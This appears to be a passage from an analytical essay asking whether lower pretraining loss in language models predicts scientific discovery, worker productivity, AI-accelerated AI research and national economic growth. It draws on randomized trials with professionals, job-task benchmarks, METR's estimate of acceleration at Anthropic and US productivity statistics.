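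Comparing fields with and without checkable answers would help to separate these causes. If low loss were mainly responsible, research ability should improve in history and biology at about the same time as in mathematics, whereas if reinforcement learning on checkable answers were the main cause, mathematics and programming should improve first. A reader of Barnett's post predicted in 2023 that code and mathematics would pull ahead, because a model can easily try things in those fields and see what happens. Mathematics has produced the clearest successes so far, which fits that prediction. But success is also easiest to demonstrate in mathematics, so models may have made progress elsewhere that is harder to recognise.

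A given level of ability is also less useful without a checker. Suppose a model wrote 4,000 papers in a field where only experts could judge them, and 372 were right. If the experts accepted 90% of the correct papers and 10% of the wrong ones, they would accept about 335 correct papers and 363 wrong ones. More than half of the accepted papers would be wrong, even though the model succeeded as often as OpenAI's did in mathematics. *Process vs. Product* raises the same difficulty for training, asking how anyone would grade a million AI-written novels.

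Yudkowsky's example of the results section suggests a better test of what prediction contributes to science. Researchers could show a base model the introduction and methods of papers published after its training data ends, and measure its loss on the main findings alone. They could then ask scientists in the field for probabilities of the same findings. A base model that beat the scientists would have learned something about the world that they had not, without any reinforcement learning. If average loss kept falling while loss on the findings stayed the same, forecasters would have little reason to expect better text prediction to produce discoveries in that field.

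## Has falling loss brought economic output and faster AI research?

Newer AI models help professionals work faster, and they complete more paid projects on their own. But much of this progress came while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat, so lower loss can't be the only cause. AI assistance also seems to have sped up research at Anthropic, although the size of the effect is uncertain. US productivity statistics don't yet show a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

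### Two trials with professionals

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and randomly assigned each one to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Each text took about ten minutes to translate, and three experienced translators graded the translations out of seven.

Translators with any model took 31% less time than those without one. Among those with a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute was associated with 12.3% less time, a grade a quarter of a point higher and 16.1% higher earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work. An analysis using the logarithm of time implies a time saving of about 9% rather than 12.3%. Results varied greatly from task to task, and training compute alone explained less than 0.5% of the variation in earnings per minute.

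Translators who were slower than the median on a test without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase in compute, while the others saved 4.9%. If research works the same way, the best scientists may gain less than average from a better model.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a larger trial, with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, such as evaluating a vendor's contract or analysing an experiment, took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of model progress cut that time by about 8%.

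The effect of compute was much less certain. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, but if compute had no effect, a difference that large would still arise by chance about 31% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from about 16% less time to 6% more. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but this split depends on the uncertain estimate for compute.

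The trial also compared people's work with the models' own answers on tasks that needed only analysis and writing.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with a model, weak or strong | about 4.3 |

People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay and submitting the strongest model's answer unchanged would often have earned that grade. A forecaster who looked only at the finished work would have concluded that better models don't improve quality.

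On tasks that required several steps with other software, the yearly time saving was 4.8% and not clearly different from zero. This is weak evidence about current agents because participants had only a text chatbot that couldn't operate the software.

### From training compute to loss

Neither trial measured pretraining loss. Connecting their results to loss requires assuming that all the models follow a single scaling law and that people worked faster because of the lower loss. Under the 2022 Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. On these assumptions, the translation result corresponds to about 12% less time for every 30% cut in reducible loss.

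Both assumptions are doubtful. Random assignment makes the groups of translators comparable, but not the models they used. A model with more training compute may also have been newer, with better data and post-training, and the trials can't show which of these helped the translators.

The largest models in the translation trial took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, and the Direct Approach's estimate for a 10,000-token paper is about 10^33. If the trends continued over those eight orders of magnitude, a translator's time would fall to about 35% of its current level and a consultant's to about 61%. But Barnett and Besiroglu expect a model trained with that much compute to do the work itself. Trials of AI assistance always include a person, so they can't show when a model could do the work alone.

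### From tasks to whole jobs

In other tests, the model does the whole task. OpenAI's 2025 *GDPval* covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. GPT-4o matched or beat the professional in roughly one comparison in eight. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the initial results, did so in just under half.

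GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, which makes them easier than much real work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) instead used 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, building designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent passed if judges thought a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

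The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%.

### Do these gains follow loss or post-training?

Most of the early gains on GDPval did not come from lower loss. The reasoning model o3 matched or beat professionals in about a third of comparisons, far more often than GPT-4o, although its base model's loss was only 0.002 nats lower than GPT-4o's. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons, with a loss little better than GPT-4's. Forecasters had almost no reason to expect either result from OpenAI's loss.

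Company revenue shows a similar pattern. Todd uses it to measure economic value, reasoning that strong competition is more likely to push prices below a product's value than above it. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year, including the years when its models' pretraining loss was nearly flat. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Part of that increase comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and makes up a rising share of the total.

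The Remote Labor Index is harder to interpret because loss and post-training both improved between October 2025 and November 2026. The best available comparison is between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which went through post-training together. They differ only slightly in loss and by 2 points on Anthropic's capability index, but Fable 5.2 passed about twice as many Remote Labor Index projects.

This could mean that small falls in loss matter a great deal for long projects, where one mistake can spoil the result, or that Fable used more inference compute per project. The odds of passing rose about 2.6-fold, while a 2-point gain on the index would raise them only about 1.2-fold at the sensitivity of 0.1 used in earlier examples. No one would have expected the doubling from either the loss or the index.

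Epoch AI offers some evidence that post-training explains why progress accelerated on other tests. Progress on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has been linear and did not accelerate when reasoning models appeared. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which would explain why scores rose faster on other tests but not on this one.

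### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Faster AI research could matter more than faster office work, since better models could help build their successors. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

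METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

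METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The table applies that guess to three estimates of the pace.

| Pace relative to the earlier period | Pace without AI's help | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 times |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 2.8 | 1.36 | 2.1 times |

The 80% figure is a judgement, and outsiders can't check most of what it is based on. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to other kinds of work.

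The main alternative is nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's gains from reinforcement learning came a year after OpenAI's. If reinforcement learning had doubled the industry's pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace. Instead, each company's pace roughly doubled once. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about how much they still contribute.

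Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's own capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

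Writing code faster doesn't speed up the rest of research. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. Coding then takes 5% of the original time and the other work still takes 60%, so the project finishes only about 1.5 times as fast. If researchers then wait for computers to run their experiments, they may see no speed-up. Differences in how teams spend their time could explain some of the gap between the two companies.

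Controlled trials of AI's effect on software developers' speed are becoming harder to run. In an earlier METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) reported that newer models probably speed developers up, but that the method had become unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes the measured benefit too small.

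Better research may cause lower loss as well as result from it. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR staff member who describes more efficient use of compute as a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. A more efficient algorithm reaches a lower loss with the same compute, so a correlation between falling loss and faster research would not show that the fall in loss came first.

### Why national productivity has hardly changed

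Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is near the low end of its range over the previous two years and close to its average since 1947. At 2.1% a year, output per hour doubles in 33 years.

Even so, growth might have been lower without AI. Merali forecasts a gain of about 20% over ten years, by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can help with (19.9%), labour's share of their cost (57%) and a 175% rise in productivity on those tasks. Spread evenly, this would add about 1.8 percentage points a year.

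The forecast is probably too high even on its own assumptions. By the first two numbers, the affected labour is at most 11.3% of the economy's costs. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for the same task, so the saving is 64% of those costs, not 175%. If people keep doing tasks in the same proportions, output rises by about 8%. Even if AI did all this work for nothing, output would rise by only about 13%. To transform the economy on this account, AI would have to do many more kinds of work or speed up the invention of new technology, which Merali's calculation leaves out.

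The aggregate effect may be weak because models aren't yet capable enough. Fable 5.2 still fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and a client has to check its work to find the failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an AI attempt costs almost nothing, and checking it costs $20. A client who tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails pays the following on average.

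| Projects the AI passes | Average cost to the client |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $215 |
| 21% | $178 |
| 41.3% | $137 |

The agent of October 2025 would have cost the client money, while Fable 5.2 would save almost a third. If checking cost $100, even Fable would lose the client money. Economic value can therefore stay at zero while ability improves steadily, and when it appears depends on the cost of checking as well as on the model.

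The other interpretation is that models are capable enough, but adoption and physical limits delay the effect. The second trial with professionals supports this for short tasks, since people failed to pass on the quality of the best models' answers. Physical limits could last longer. If a drug takes ten years to develop and seven of those are clinical trials, a model that did everything else instantly would still leave seven years, however low its pretraining loss.

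Slow adoption and limited model ability probably each hold back output, but in different kinds of work. For office tasks of under an hour, the best models working alone already do better than most people working with them, so the obstacle is mainly how people use them. For projects of a day or more, the models' ability still seems to be the main obstacle. Researchers could test this by following firms that keep the same model for a year. Slow adoption would be the better explanation if output per hour kept rising during that year, and limited ability would be if it rose only when the firms switched to a better model.

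### What a forecast of transformation would have to predict

A target loss for transformative AI has to predict both test performance and how much of the economy's work AI could do at a lower cost than people, including the cost of checking the AI's work. The forecaster must then estimate how quickly firms would adopt the AI and how much it would speed up the development of new technology. Adoption can't be inferred from loss, so estimating it requires separate evidence.

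The Remote Labor Index could test the part about ability to do paid work if a forecaster published in advance the pass rate they expect at a loss of 0.70 and a budget per project. But the index covers only computer-based projects, so even a perfect score would not show ability to do construction, nursing or laboratory work.

A capability index is an awkward test of whether AI research has sped up, because post-training can raise the index directly. A better test would be how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed loss is falling. If it used to fall threefold a year and now falls ninefold, the pace of research on pretraining algorithms has doubled on a logarithmic scale. This test would require OpenAI and Anthropic to publish training compute alongside their loss records. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also proposes tracking the share of model development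 that AI does. That share would help explain a faster pace of research, but Google DeepMind's October report shows that it can be high even when research hasn't sped up.

Output per hour is the most direct test of economic transformation, but also the slowest. In the US it grew about 3% a year for roughly a decade around 2000, as computers and the internet spread, so a rise to 3% wouldn't be enough to show that AI had transformed the economy. Sustained growth of 20% a year, which doubles output per hour in less than four years, would be hard to explain without transformative AI. Anyone who forecasts transformative AI at a given loss should therefore also state a growth rate and how many years without it would count against the forecast.
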